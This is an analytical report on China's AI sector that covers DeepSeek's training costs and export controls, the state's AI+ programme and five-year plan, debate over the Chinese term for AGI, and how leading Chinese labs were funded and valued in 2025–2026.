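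DeepSeek ran the tests on its own models but took o1's scores from OpenAI, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so small differences between the scores mean little. R1 was about level with o1 in mathematics and programming contests and well behind it in factual knowledge. On January 24, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. That ranking adjusted for style and rested on only a few days of votes for R1. Still, it is fair to say that DeepSeek had joined the leading group, about four months after OpenAI first showed a model of this type.

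DeepSeek published R1's parameters under a licence that allows almost any use. It also released six smaller models, made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the 800,000 examples. By September 2025, users had downloaded R1 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

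### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in just under two months, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. It calculated the cost by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
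| V3: total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |
| R1, including R1-Zero and example data | 147,000 | $0.294 million |

The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D can be used to check the figure of 2.664 million chip-hours. It gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which works out to about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip. That is 34% of the H800's top 16-bit speed, or 17% of its 8-bit speed, which is about twice as high. Both shares are within the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume.

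The stated hours therefore fit the stated model, so there is no need to suppose DeepSeek used a larger, hidden cluster for this run. But this check depends on the number of training tokens. Dario Amodei, who heads the American competitor Anthropic, took the cost at face value in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He pointed out, however, that outsiders can verify a model's size but not how much text it was trained on.

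DeepSeek's engineers wrote that the $5.576 million excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure is based on a rental price, so it also leaves out staff, failed attempts and the purchase of the chips. At Amodei's rough prices, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would cost about $20,000 each, or some $40 million in total. If the final run used about the same share of research compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek spent perhaps $25 million to $56 million on research compute to develop V3, though this is a guess based on three other companies.

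DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 in January 2025. It added the $294,000 figure during peer review at the journal Nature, and heise online's *Deepseek-R1* reported it under a headline about training for less than $300,000. The figure covers only the last stage of training, which depended on the existing V3 model. It also omits preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model.

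### Had money and chips stopped mattering?

Governments reacted quickly. China's premier, Li Qiang, had invited Liang to a meeting on the government's draft annual work report, according to a profile of Liang by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). President Donald Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called on January 30 for proposals to build an Indian foundation model. Russia's Sber announced plans for joint AI research with Chinese scientists.

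Many commentators concluded that a leading model now cost very little and that US controls on chip sales to China had failed. Amodei disputed both claims within days. He had an interest in the outcome because he had been campaigning for stricter controls, but most of his arguments can be checked.

Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier, cost a few tens of millions of dollars, far less than the billions that people were comparing with DeepSeek's $6 million. He guessed that the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, which is within the twofold to sixfold range of the 2024 estimate mentioned earlier. He also judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet by enough to halve the expected cost again, so it should have cost about an eighth as much. If Sonnet cost $30 million to $50 million, an eighth is about $4 million to $6 million,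 close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 was excellent engineering, as Amodei said, but its cost was roughly what the trend would predict.

The lab's total spending is harder to establish. Dylan Patel, an analyst at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, guessed that DeepSeek had access to 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. DeepSeek has never confirmed that number. Amodei valued 50,000 such chips at about $1 billion and concluded that the company's overall spending was not vastly different from that of American labs. The 10,000 A100s and 2,048 H800s alone come to roughly $200 million, which is still more than thirty times the cost of the final run.

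Liang had told Yu in 2023 that copying a model from published papers is cheap, while research costs more because it needs many experiments. A government that could hire an equally good team could perhaps use DeepSeek's report to reproduce V3 for tens of millions of dollars. Developing the methods in the first place required a rich owner who did not ask for a quick return.

DeepSeek's later experience also suggests that a little money is not enough. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), a translation of an unofficial recording that Liang has not confirmed, he tells investors that DeepSeek cannot afford as much expert-labelled training data as American labs buy. He later blames a shortage of time more than money, so his remark about data is only limited evidence. He also says the government "won't give me a single cent".

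The evidence that chip controls had failed was weaker still. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and DeepSeek probably bought its H800s before then. V3 therefore shows what a good team could do with chips allowed under the first version of the rules, but is not much evidence about how well the stricter version worked. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek also had some H100s, which were banned throughout and so would have been smuggled, although Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied with the controls. Amodei took the mixture of chips as a sign that the rules were working, because otherwise DeepSeek would have had only H100s. His reading is generous, because any smuggled H100s would also show that some banned chips were getting through.

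He also denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's inventiveness. The V3 report gives some evidence against this. Nvidia had made the H800 for China by slowing the connections between chips, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around slow communication. Asked in July 2024 whether he planned to raise funds, Liang said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that Chinese labs needed up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result, because their training methods and use of data were less efficient. This made any shortage of chips worse.

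V3's final training run used 2,048 chips, but Amodei expected the most capable models of 2026 and 2027 to require millions. His main argument was that smugglers might hide tens of thousands of chips but could hardly hide millions.

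## China's state programme in 2025 and 2026: adoption targets, funds and the place of general-purpose AI

In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi Jinping held a second Politburo study session on AI, nearly seven years after the first. According to Johnson, the Jamestown Foundation researcher, Xi told China's top leaders to "win the advantage" in AI and asked for progress in basic theory and for hardware and software under Chinese control. He also wanted companies to lead in bringing research into industry. Over the next eleven months, the government turned these goals into a programme through a series of documents. Most of the programme's numerical targets for AI concern how widely people and companies use it, and none sets a level of ability for Chinese models to reach.

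### The AI+ Opinions and what followed

The main document is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or AI+ Opinions. In Chinese government, "opinions" are instructions that ministries and provinces work out in detail. The State Council chose six fields for AI adoption: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also wants China to have become a smart economy and society by 2035, but set no numerical target for this goal.

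The suggested uses include crop breeding, medical diagnosis, city planning and companionship for old people. The State Council devotes one paragraph to the models themselves, asking for work on several technical approaches and on more efficient training. As in 2017, there is no total budget.

Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, compares AI+ with "Internet Plus", a 2015 policy in which AI was only the eleventh item. In those years, private companies such as Meituan and Didi moved restaurant deliveries and taxis online, and officials now seem to hope that companies will spread AI in a similar way.

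Eight government bodies, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), applied the idea to factories in MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). By 2027 they want three to five general-purpose large models used deeply in manufacturing, as well as 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical applications. These targets are easier to measure than an adoption rate, although nobody has defined how good an agent must be to qualify. Regulators had approved more than a hundred large models by early 2024, so the ministries apparently expect industry to settle on very few of them.

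In March 2026 the national legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. His count appears in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by China specialists. The new plan repeats the AI+ programme and adds a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. Under the plan, officials are to study whether to build "ultra-large" computing clusters.

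The plan also gives companies more say in state-funded projects. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, notes in the same collection that state universities and institutes produce a much larger share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and that companies often fail to use these breakthroughs. The planners therefore promise leading companies more freedom to choose technical approaches, partners and spending on such projects. Chinese planners do not choose a model design and order a laboratory to build it. Murphy adds that the plan lacks specifics, such as which companies would get data from state research.

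### What a 70% adoption rate would measure

In the original text, China's State Council sets the percentage target for applications "such as" new smart devices and agents, but does not say whether the percentage is a share of people, companies or devices sold. The English translation used above omits the word "applications", which makes the target sound more precise than it is.

Geopolitechs reads the 70% target for 2027 as a share of people, meaning that AI would be part of daily life for over 70% of the population, much as mobile payments are now. That is a reasonable guess, but the difficulty of the target depends heavily on what is counted. The State Council's examples of smart devices include AI phones, computers, connected cars and wearables. If owning one of these is enough, China could come close to the target as people replace their old phones, even if some of them never open the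 assistant. If the target counts companies that give real work to agents, reaching 70% by 2027 would be extraordinary.

Local governments have adopted the number anyway. In December 2025 Chongqing's city government, which runs a region of more than 30 million people in the south-west, promised to pass 70% in 2026, a year ahead of the country, and 80% in 2027. Its detailed plan followed in July 2026, the Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). These are some of the indicators in it:

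| Indicator | 2025 | 2030 target |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 392 | 1,000 |
| High-quality datasets | 85 | 5,000 |
| AI computing power the city can schedule (petaflops) | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Adoption of smart devices, agents and similar applications | – | 90% |
| Core industry of the smart economy | – | 250 billion yuan |

Chongqing counted its companies and datasets but left the 2025 adoption rate blank. It had promised a 70% rate for the current year without publishing a baseline, and its plan includes building a statistical system that might eventually provide one. The city also classes the adoption rate as "expected" rather than "binding". The binding indicators cover censorship and safety. At most 5% of training data may contain illegal information, and at least 90% of model outputs must pass inspection.

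Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment for MERICS, describes the national percentages as aspirations that show officials and companies where the leadership wants them to put their effort. This fits Chongqing's blank cell, and it means that an announcement in 2027 that the targets had been met would prove little. Arcesati would rather see whether output per worker rises in each industry. An adoption rate counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a month the same as a programmer who uses an agent all day, and it doesn't show how good the underlying model is or who made it.

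The targets could still matter indirectly for general-purpose AI. If factories and ministries buy more AI services, Chinese labs earn more money to spend on training. But many Chinese AI companies are struggling to make a profit, as Arcesati points out, and customers who only need to meet a quota may choose the cheapest product.

### Who pays, and how

The central government's most visible AI investor is the National AI Industry Investment Fund. A state fund for the chip industry and a Shanghai fund manager founded it in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Most of that is indirectly public money, because the chip fund's shareholders include the finance ministry and the big state banks.

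The AI fund would be a fortune for a single lab but is modest for a national programme. Bengio and colleagues expected the compute for one next-generation frontier training run to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. The whole fund would pay for about eight runs at the lower price and less than one at the higher price. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the government planned up to 500 billion yuan in additional subsidies for semiconductor companies, eight times the AI fund's capital.

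In the AI+ Opinions, the State Council also asks for "patient capital", clearer ways for the state to share risks and sell its stakes, and better methods of judging state investments in AI. The last request is sensible, because an official who must show a safe return every year is unlikely to back a lab that may earn nothing for five years.

Banks lend much larger sums, though to a much wider group of companies. Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writes in the DigiChina forum that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. In March 2026 some major banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%. Loans suit companies with steady sales or collateral, and young AI labs usually have neither. Chongqing wants to let AI companies use their models, patents and data-use rights as collateral. That would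 help them borrow, but models lose value very quickly, and a bank that seized one after two years might find a better one available for free.

Public purchasing gives Chinese suppliers another advantage. The finance ministry has proposed that government buyers count the price of a domestic product as 20% lower when they compare bids. If a Chinese supplier asks for 120 yuan and a foreign one for 100, the buyer would count the Chinese bid as 96 and choose it. When price alone decides, a domestic supplier could charge almost 25% more and still win. The five-year plan also allows government bodies to buy computing services, so this preference could extend from office equipment to the chips that run AI models.

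Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, writes in the same forum that subsidies have also reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The direct saving is small for a lab training a model. If energy is 2–6% of development costs, as Epoch AI estimated for several large models, halving the power bill saves 1–3%. The subsidy matters more to a data centre that runs models for customers day and night, and it may be enough to persuade operators to choose a somewhat worse Chinese chip over an American one.

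Many cities give companies compute vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting AI chips. MIIT and its partners encourage this and suggest offering vouchers for using models as well. Chongqing's municipal government is considering "token vouchers", which would presumably pay for a model's output by the amount of text. Vouchers let a start-up test a product at little cost, but no one uses them to train frontier models.

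Sun concludes that the state makes it cheaper for companies to do what it wants, rather than ordering them to build particular models or use particular chips. Z.ai adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the plan was final, because in practice it needed to support Chinese hardware to win large public contracts. Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips of its own design and serves more than 400 clients from clusters built with domestic chips.

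Sun's description is convincing, but it is hard to know how much of this the subsidies caused. American export controls gave the same companies a strong reason to find other chips. DeepSeek's open-weight releases, which Sun also cites as commercial decisions that happen to serve the state's aims, began well before AI+. Sun worries about what will happen if the technologies favoured by the subsidies turn out to be poor choices.

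### Idle data centres and scarce chips

Local enthusiasm has already led to waste. In the years before the plan, local governments rushed to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without checking whether the grid could supply them or whether anyone wanted the capacity. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, describes this in the DigiChina forum and interprets the plan's call for "orderly construction" as the central government trying to regain control over what gets built where. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, a brief by Kong and Li (2026) for the National University of Singapore, also warns of emerging overcapacity. Schaefer does not say how much computing power is idle, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

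At the same time, China does not have enough AI chips. China Electronics News (2026), a trade newspaper, acknowledged in August that the supply of computing power was still insufficient and that some of the country's technologies were still behind. Both can be true because a small data centre in a remote province may have old chips, or too few good ones for the work needed, while a lab in Hangzhou waits for capacity.

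Schaefer blames part of the mismatch on state companies and government offices that run their own machines instead of renting from large cloud providers. She cites an estimate by CAICT, a state-backed think tank, that cloud use is about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. These percentages measure how far organisations rely on cloud services, not how many machines are idle. But hundreds of small operators competing for the same scarce chips will use them less efficiently than a few big ones.

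The government's main remedy is a national computing network. Data centres report their spare capacity to scheduling platforms, which send them jobs from elsewhere. The network works alongside the "East Data, West Computing" policy, which puts data centres in western China, where land and electricity are cheap, to serve the crowded east coast. Chongqing, for example, plans to draw computing power from Hami in Xinjiang, well over a thousand kilometres away. According to MLex's *China's five-year energy plan backs AI integration, green power for data centers*, the new energy plan ties where computing facilities are built to the power supply.

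Scheduling should work well for jobs that fit into one data centre, such as answering chatbot questions or training small models for factories. It should work less well for training a frontier model, because spare chips in twenty places cannot easily replace one large cluster. DeepSeek's engineers struggled with slow connections between chips even within a single cluster, and connections between distant cities are far slower.

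Chongqing aims to have 150,000 petaflops of computing power by 2030. If the city is counting 16-bit operations, this equals roughly 150,000 H800 chips, or about a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Memphis. It may also be spread over many sites. Kong and Li point out that Chinese data centres use many kinds of hardware with incompatible software, so moving a job between them can mean rewriting part of it.

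Schaefer thinks the focus on efficiency is wise because the state can do little more to speed up advanced chip engineering but can directly improve how China uses the chips it has. She is probably right about adoption, but for frontier models the feasibility study on ultra-large clusters matters more than the scheduling network.

### Does Beijing want general-purpose AI?

The argument depends partly on the meaning of a Chinese term, 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*). The first two characters mean "in general use" or "suitable for many purposes", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". The first two also appear in the Chinese for "general-purpose technology", but Chinese researchers use the full term to translate "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). An official who writes it may therefore mean AGI or just AI that is useful for many jobs.

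Johnson thinks AGI in the strong sense is a top-priority project of the Communist Party. He argues that the leadership pursues frontier breakthroughs and wide use of AI together, with each supporting the other, so a document that focuses on applications does not show a lack of interest in AGI. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer and an editor of the DigiChina forum, thinks Beijing regards AGI as worth researching but has not staked the country's future on it. She notes that the five-year plan only encourages "exploration of development pathways" towards 通用人工智能, and that the term does not appear in the government's 2026 work report, its list of tasks for the year. She prefers to translate the term as "general-purpose AI", meaning a tool with many uses.

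Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Whether it is the first depends on how one reads the 2017 plan, which used the same words once, in a list of research topics. The new mention carries more weight than the earlier one. In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that the phrase is old and simply means general-purpose AI. The reply is that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that the priorities in five-year plans usually affect officials' promotions.

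The plan's sentence on 通用人工智能 also encourages innovation in agents, robots and groups of cooperating machines. The next sentence calls for developing general large models and industry-specific models side by side, using a different term, 通用大模型, for the general ones. This is a problem for Costigan's translation. China already had plenty of models with many uses in 2026, so there was no need to explore pathways to them. The planners must have meant something that did not yet exist, which is closer to AGI as Americans use the term.

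In the same passage, however, the planners want to "accelerate" breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology but only to "explore" the route to 通用人工智能, which suggests that it is a lower priority. Chinese officials choose such words carefully, and by writing "explore" they avoid committing any ministry to a result or a date. Costigan's account of the priorities is therefore better supported than her translation.

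Local documents show that officials use the term loosely. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government asks its general AI institute to develop 通用人工智能 that can generalise across fields, learn and evolve by itself, and make decisions driven by values. Two sentences later it wants to apply the technology to emergency services, health care, education and transport. It thus uses the same term for something like AGI and for ordinary software. In April 2025, according to Johnson, Shanghai counted robots, scientific models and brain-inspired computing as branches of AGI, a definition so broad that a city can support AGI without changing what it already does.

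Johnson's national evidence is weaker than his headline. Neither Xi's remarks at the April session nor the AI+ Opinions mention AGI. Johnson treats agents and foundation models as "applied AGI", but by that definition every country that promotes AI agents is in the race. He also cites an MIIT meeting in June 2025, but the officials there discussed general large models, which already existed. He is right that applications and frontier research support each other, but by that reasoning almost any spending on AI would count as evidence for his thesis, and it is hard to imagine what could count against it.

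His claims about research and companies are better supported. Officials clearly take the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously. The state has backed work on it since at least 2020, when BIGAI opened in Beijing, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a centre for AGI software in 2024. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, and the government has not visibly discouraged such talk.

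Costigan's point about the work report is weaker evidence than it seems, because a distant research goal would be out of place in a list of jobs for one year. The jobs the report does list are more informative. According to China Electronics News, the government asked for smart devices and agents to spread faster and for commercial use of AI at scale in key industries. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis, finds the same emphasis on spreading existing technology in both the plan and the report. *China's Next Technology Push*, from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, reaches a similar conclusion.

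How a government allocates money and chips is better evidence of its priorities than the terms it uses. A government that had made AGI its first priority, and believed as the American labs do that AGI requires enormous training runs, would gather its best chips in a few places and give them to its strongest teams. China's published programme mostly spreads resources across provinces, factories and small companies. A secret project would not appear in these documents, but one large enough to matter would need chips and electricity that are hard to hide. For now, the Chinese organisations that openly aim at AGI and train the country's best models are companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which set that goal themselves.

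## Chinese labs and their money in 2026

Four Chinese start-ups that train their own large models, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax, raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion), partly by selling shares on the stock market. The American research firm Rhodium Group made these estimates, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The start-ups compete with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, three much larger companies that pay for their models mainly with earnings from online shopping, advertising and games.

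### Seven developers

| Company | Who controls it | Recent model | Weights | Annualised model revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng | V4 | Open | $0.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Founder Yang Zhilin | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $1.0 billion |
| Z.ai | Listed in Hong Kong | GLM 5.3 | Open | $1.6–1.8 billion |
| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong; founder Yan Junjie holds most votes | M4 | Open for earlier models in the series | $0.8 billion |
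| Alibaba | Listed company | Qwen4-Max | Closed; many other Qwen models open | $2.4 billion |
| ByteDance | Unlisted company | Doubao 2.1 Lite; Seedance for video | Mostly closed | $4.0 billion |
| Tencent | Listed company | Hunyuan family | Some open | – |

Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Rhodium's estimates are for months between March and August 2026, and China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) lists most of them. Z.ai gave investors the higher of its figures. Together with Kuaishou, which makes the video generator Kling, these companies had annualised revenue of about $10.7 billion from models, roughly a tenth of the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic.

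DeepSeek has the clearest aim. Liang told investors in May 2026 that he was still pursuing AGI and was interested only in work that would make the models more intelligent (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax also say they are working towards AGI. Alibaba shares this ambition but also needs customers for its cloud business.

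ByteDance and Tencent earn much of their return from AI indirectly. Tencent's advertising revenue rose 22% to 43.6 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, and the company credits AI with making its advertisements more effective. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has more than 200 million daily users but brings in less than 1 million yuan a day, according to 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026), a commentary on Rhodium's report. That is less than about $54 million a year, so nearly all of ByteDance's $4 billion must come from elsewhere, probably from businesses that use its models through its cloud service.

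The start-ups' founders have kept control. WireScreen (2026), a company that analyses Chinese corporate filings, found that Liang held 81.6% of DeepSeek's main company and Yang 51.8% of Moonshot's Beijing company. At MiniMax, Yan's holding companies own less than a quarter of the shares but control the company because those shares carry extra votes. WireScreen also found that Tencent had invested in all five leading start-ups it examined and Alibaba in three, so both are funding competitors to their own models.

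### Why firms give models away, and why some hold back

Giving away a model makes sense for a company that sells something else. Alibaba publishes Qwen models and earns money when people run them on its cloud. Z.ai's licence allows almost any commercial use, which suits the companies and government offices that want to run a model on their own machines. Open weights also help a little-known Chinese company win foreign customers. Moonshot has earned more than half its revenue abroad since late 2025, and MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2026.

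Chinese labs might not earn much more at home even if they kept their weights secret. When ByteDance tested monthly subscriptions of 68, 200 and 500 yuan for Doubao in May, many users complained that the free version would get worse. Even after price rises this year, most leading Chinese models complete a standard task for $0.04 to $0.50, compared with $2 to $4 for the best Claude models.

Open weights cost a lab revenue because any cloud company can offer the model without paying the developer. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) gives an example from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose between models. On one day in September, companies other than Z.ai handled about 75% of the text that users there sent to or received from Z.ai's GLM-5. This figure covers only one marketplace on one day.

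Moonshot is trying to recover some of this money. Storing the 2.8 trillion parameters of its Kimi K3 model at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and running the model would take more. Few businesses can run it themselves, so Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from offering K3. By early November, the companies had not agreed on the share or how to audit it.

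Alibaba launched its newest top model, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November without releasing the weights and claimed that its performance rivals that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that a month earlier, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, had called open source Europe's best opportunity in AI. Alibaba had also withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025, so the decision isn't quite a reversal. The most likely reason for it is that giving away the best model to attract cloud customers brings in little profit. Alibaba's cloud business had a profit margin of only 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 39% at Amazon's.

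Safety is another reason for caution. A company that runs a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and shut down accounts, but no company can recall weights that people have downloaded. Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, and published the weights on November 4. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the omission reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model. The precaution was sensible, but it removed less than a fifth of the improvement, so the public still got a much better hacking tool than before. Anyone with suitable data and enough chips could also try to train the missing skills back in.

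### DeepSeek's first outside money

DeepSeek turned investors away until 2026. In May of that year, the Chinese business magazine Caixin (2026) reported that DeepSeek was raising money. A venture capitalist told the magazine that the company wanted to pay for better models and to offer its staff shares so that they would not leave for competitors that were going public. Several people in the market told Caixin that foreign investors could not take part.

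The first round, which closed in June 2026, raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and valued the company at about 400 billion yuan, including the new money. Liang was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan of his own, although many people had expected the state's main chip fund to lead the round. The other investors put in about 30 billion yuan, which would buy about 7.5% of the company at that valuation.

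Tencent invested 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek, and the battery maker CATL and its chairman invested 5 billion. Most of the details come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as summarised in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (智东西). Investors had to put their money into an entity held by Liang, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. Only the national AI fund was exempt from these terms. It invested 1 billion yuan, a tenth of what Tencent did, so state-linked investors supplied just 2% of the round.

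DeepSeek soon began a second funding round with a target of 50 billion yuan, which it doubled partway through. By the end of October, it had reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. Tencent invested another 10 billion yuan, and CATL's side invested 10 billion.

Yicai attributes the larger target to heavy demand, while The Information's sources cited chip prices and fear that an AI bubble might burst. During the four months of fundraising, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. If DeepSeek had spent the whole round on these servers, it could have bought about 56,000 chips at the old price or 44,000 at the new one.

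The two rounds together brought in about $23 billion. If DeepSeek spent all of it on research compute and devoted a tenth of that to final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, it would have $2.3 billion for those runs. That would pay for two next-generation runs at the lowest price Bengio and colleagues expected. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes Liang as saying that "we simply can't afford to train the largest models". Liang may have said this before the second round, but the claim would not be absurd even with the full $23 billion.

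### Checking the second round and the state's share

DeepSeek has not announced how much it raised, but company records allow a rough check. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, the partnership that holds the new investors' money owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, and the round valued the company at about 615.5 billion yuan. The stake is therefore worth:

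0.173 × 615.5 billion = 106.5 billion yuan

This is within 1% of the reported 105.5 billion yuan. But the check may be partly circular. The 615.5 billion valuation is exactly 510 billion more than the reported sum, so someone may have calculated it by adding that sum to an agreed value of 510 billion.

Registered capital, a nominal sum recorded when a company issues shares, is a better check on the stake. DeepSeek's rose from about 16.5 million to 19.9 million yuan, an increase equal to 17.1% of the new total. Almost all of the stake therefore seems to consist of new shares, so the money would have gone to DeepSeek rather than to earlier shareholders. If Liang bought none of the new shares, his holding would have fallen from 81.6% to about 67%.

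The same records give a minimum for the state's share. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, and an entity under Citic Securities, a broker whose largest shareholder is a state-owned group, each contributed about 7.7%:

2 × 7.7% = 15.4% of the round, or about 16.2 billion yuan

The Information reports that the national AI fund put in another 1 billion yuan. China Telecom, the investment bank CICC and the insurer China Life each put in at least 2 billion. These minimums bring total state investment to about 23 billion yuan, or 22% of the round. The Information gives a higher figure of 27%, or about 28.5 billion yuan. That is plausible because some of the three probably paid more than the minimum, and the state-owned chipmaker SMIC also invested an undisclosed sum.

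Over both rounds, state investors supplied about 19% of the money and technology companies 42%. The true state share could be higher, because some of the venture firms in the round may also have been investing public money. Caixin reported in May that new money for Chinese venture capital came mainly from state-backed investors in yuan funds. However, the Citic entity may have been investing for private clients, which would lower the state share.

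Liang complained about getting no money from the government, but state-linked investors had put almost 30 billion yuan into DeepSeek by October. They bought shares, however, and may expect a profit, and a telecoms company that sells cloud services has commercial reasons to want a stake. Nothing in the published terms gives these investors a say in what DeepSeek trains.

### Hong Kong and the stock market

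Z.ai went public in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026. MiniMax followed a day later, and its shares more than doubled on their first day. The two labs and two Chinese chip companies that listed at about the same time raised a combined HK$17.7 billion (about $2.3 billion), according to Caixin.

Z.ai got 85% of its revenue from installing models on customers' own machines, while MiniMax got 71% from consumer apps, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). Both lost more than ten times their revenue. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder, warned soon after the listing that the gap with the United States "may actually be widening", as The Standard's *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains* reports.

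Z.ai's annualised revenue then rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. But its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, fell from 41% in 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's fell from 25% to 18%. At a 26% margin, revenue of $1.6 billion leaves about $420 million a year for research, salaries and other expenses, less than half the lowest expected cost of one next-generation frontier training run.

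The start-ups therefore depend on selling shares, because they lack the collateral for large loans, whereas Alibaba or Tencent can borrow against a data centre. Investors have been willing to pay high prices relative to the start-ups' revenue. Moonshot's valuation rose from $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August 2026, about 50 times its annualised revenue. Rhodium put the same multiple at 163 for DeepSeek. It was 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic.

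Z.ai's and MiniMax's shares dropped sharply once early investors could sell, and the STAR 50, an index of technology companies on the Shanghai exchange, fell 43% between late July and late November. The fall comes at a bad time for DeepSeek, which has hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing on the same exchange. DeepSeek might have struggled to raise its second funding round if it had waited a few more months.

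### Rhodium's count of spending and revenue

In Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright estimate that Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, 103% more than in 2025. They expect another 39% increase in 2027. The 2026 total is only 15–20% of American spending.

Tian and Wright examined the finances of 13 companies:

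- the internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
- Huawei and the state-owned telecoms companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom
- the model developers Z.ai and MiniMax
- the data-centre operators GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei

The state controls three of the 13 companies, so the total is not all private spending. Rhodium describes all 13 as listed, although Huawei's shares are not publicly traded.

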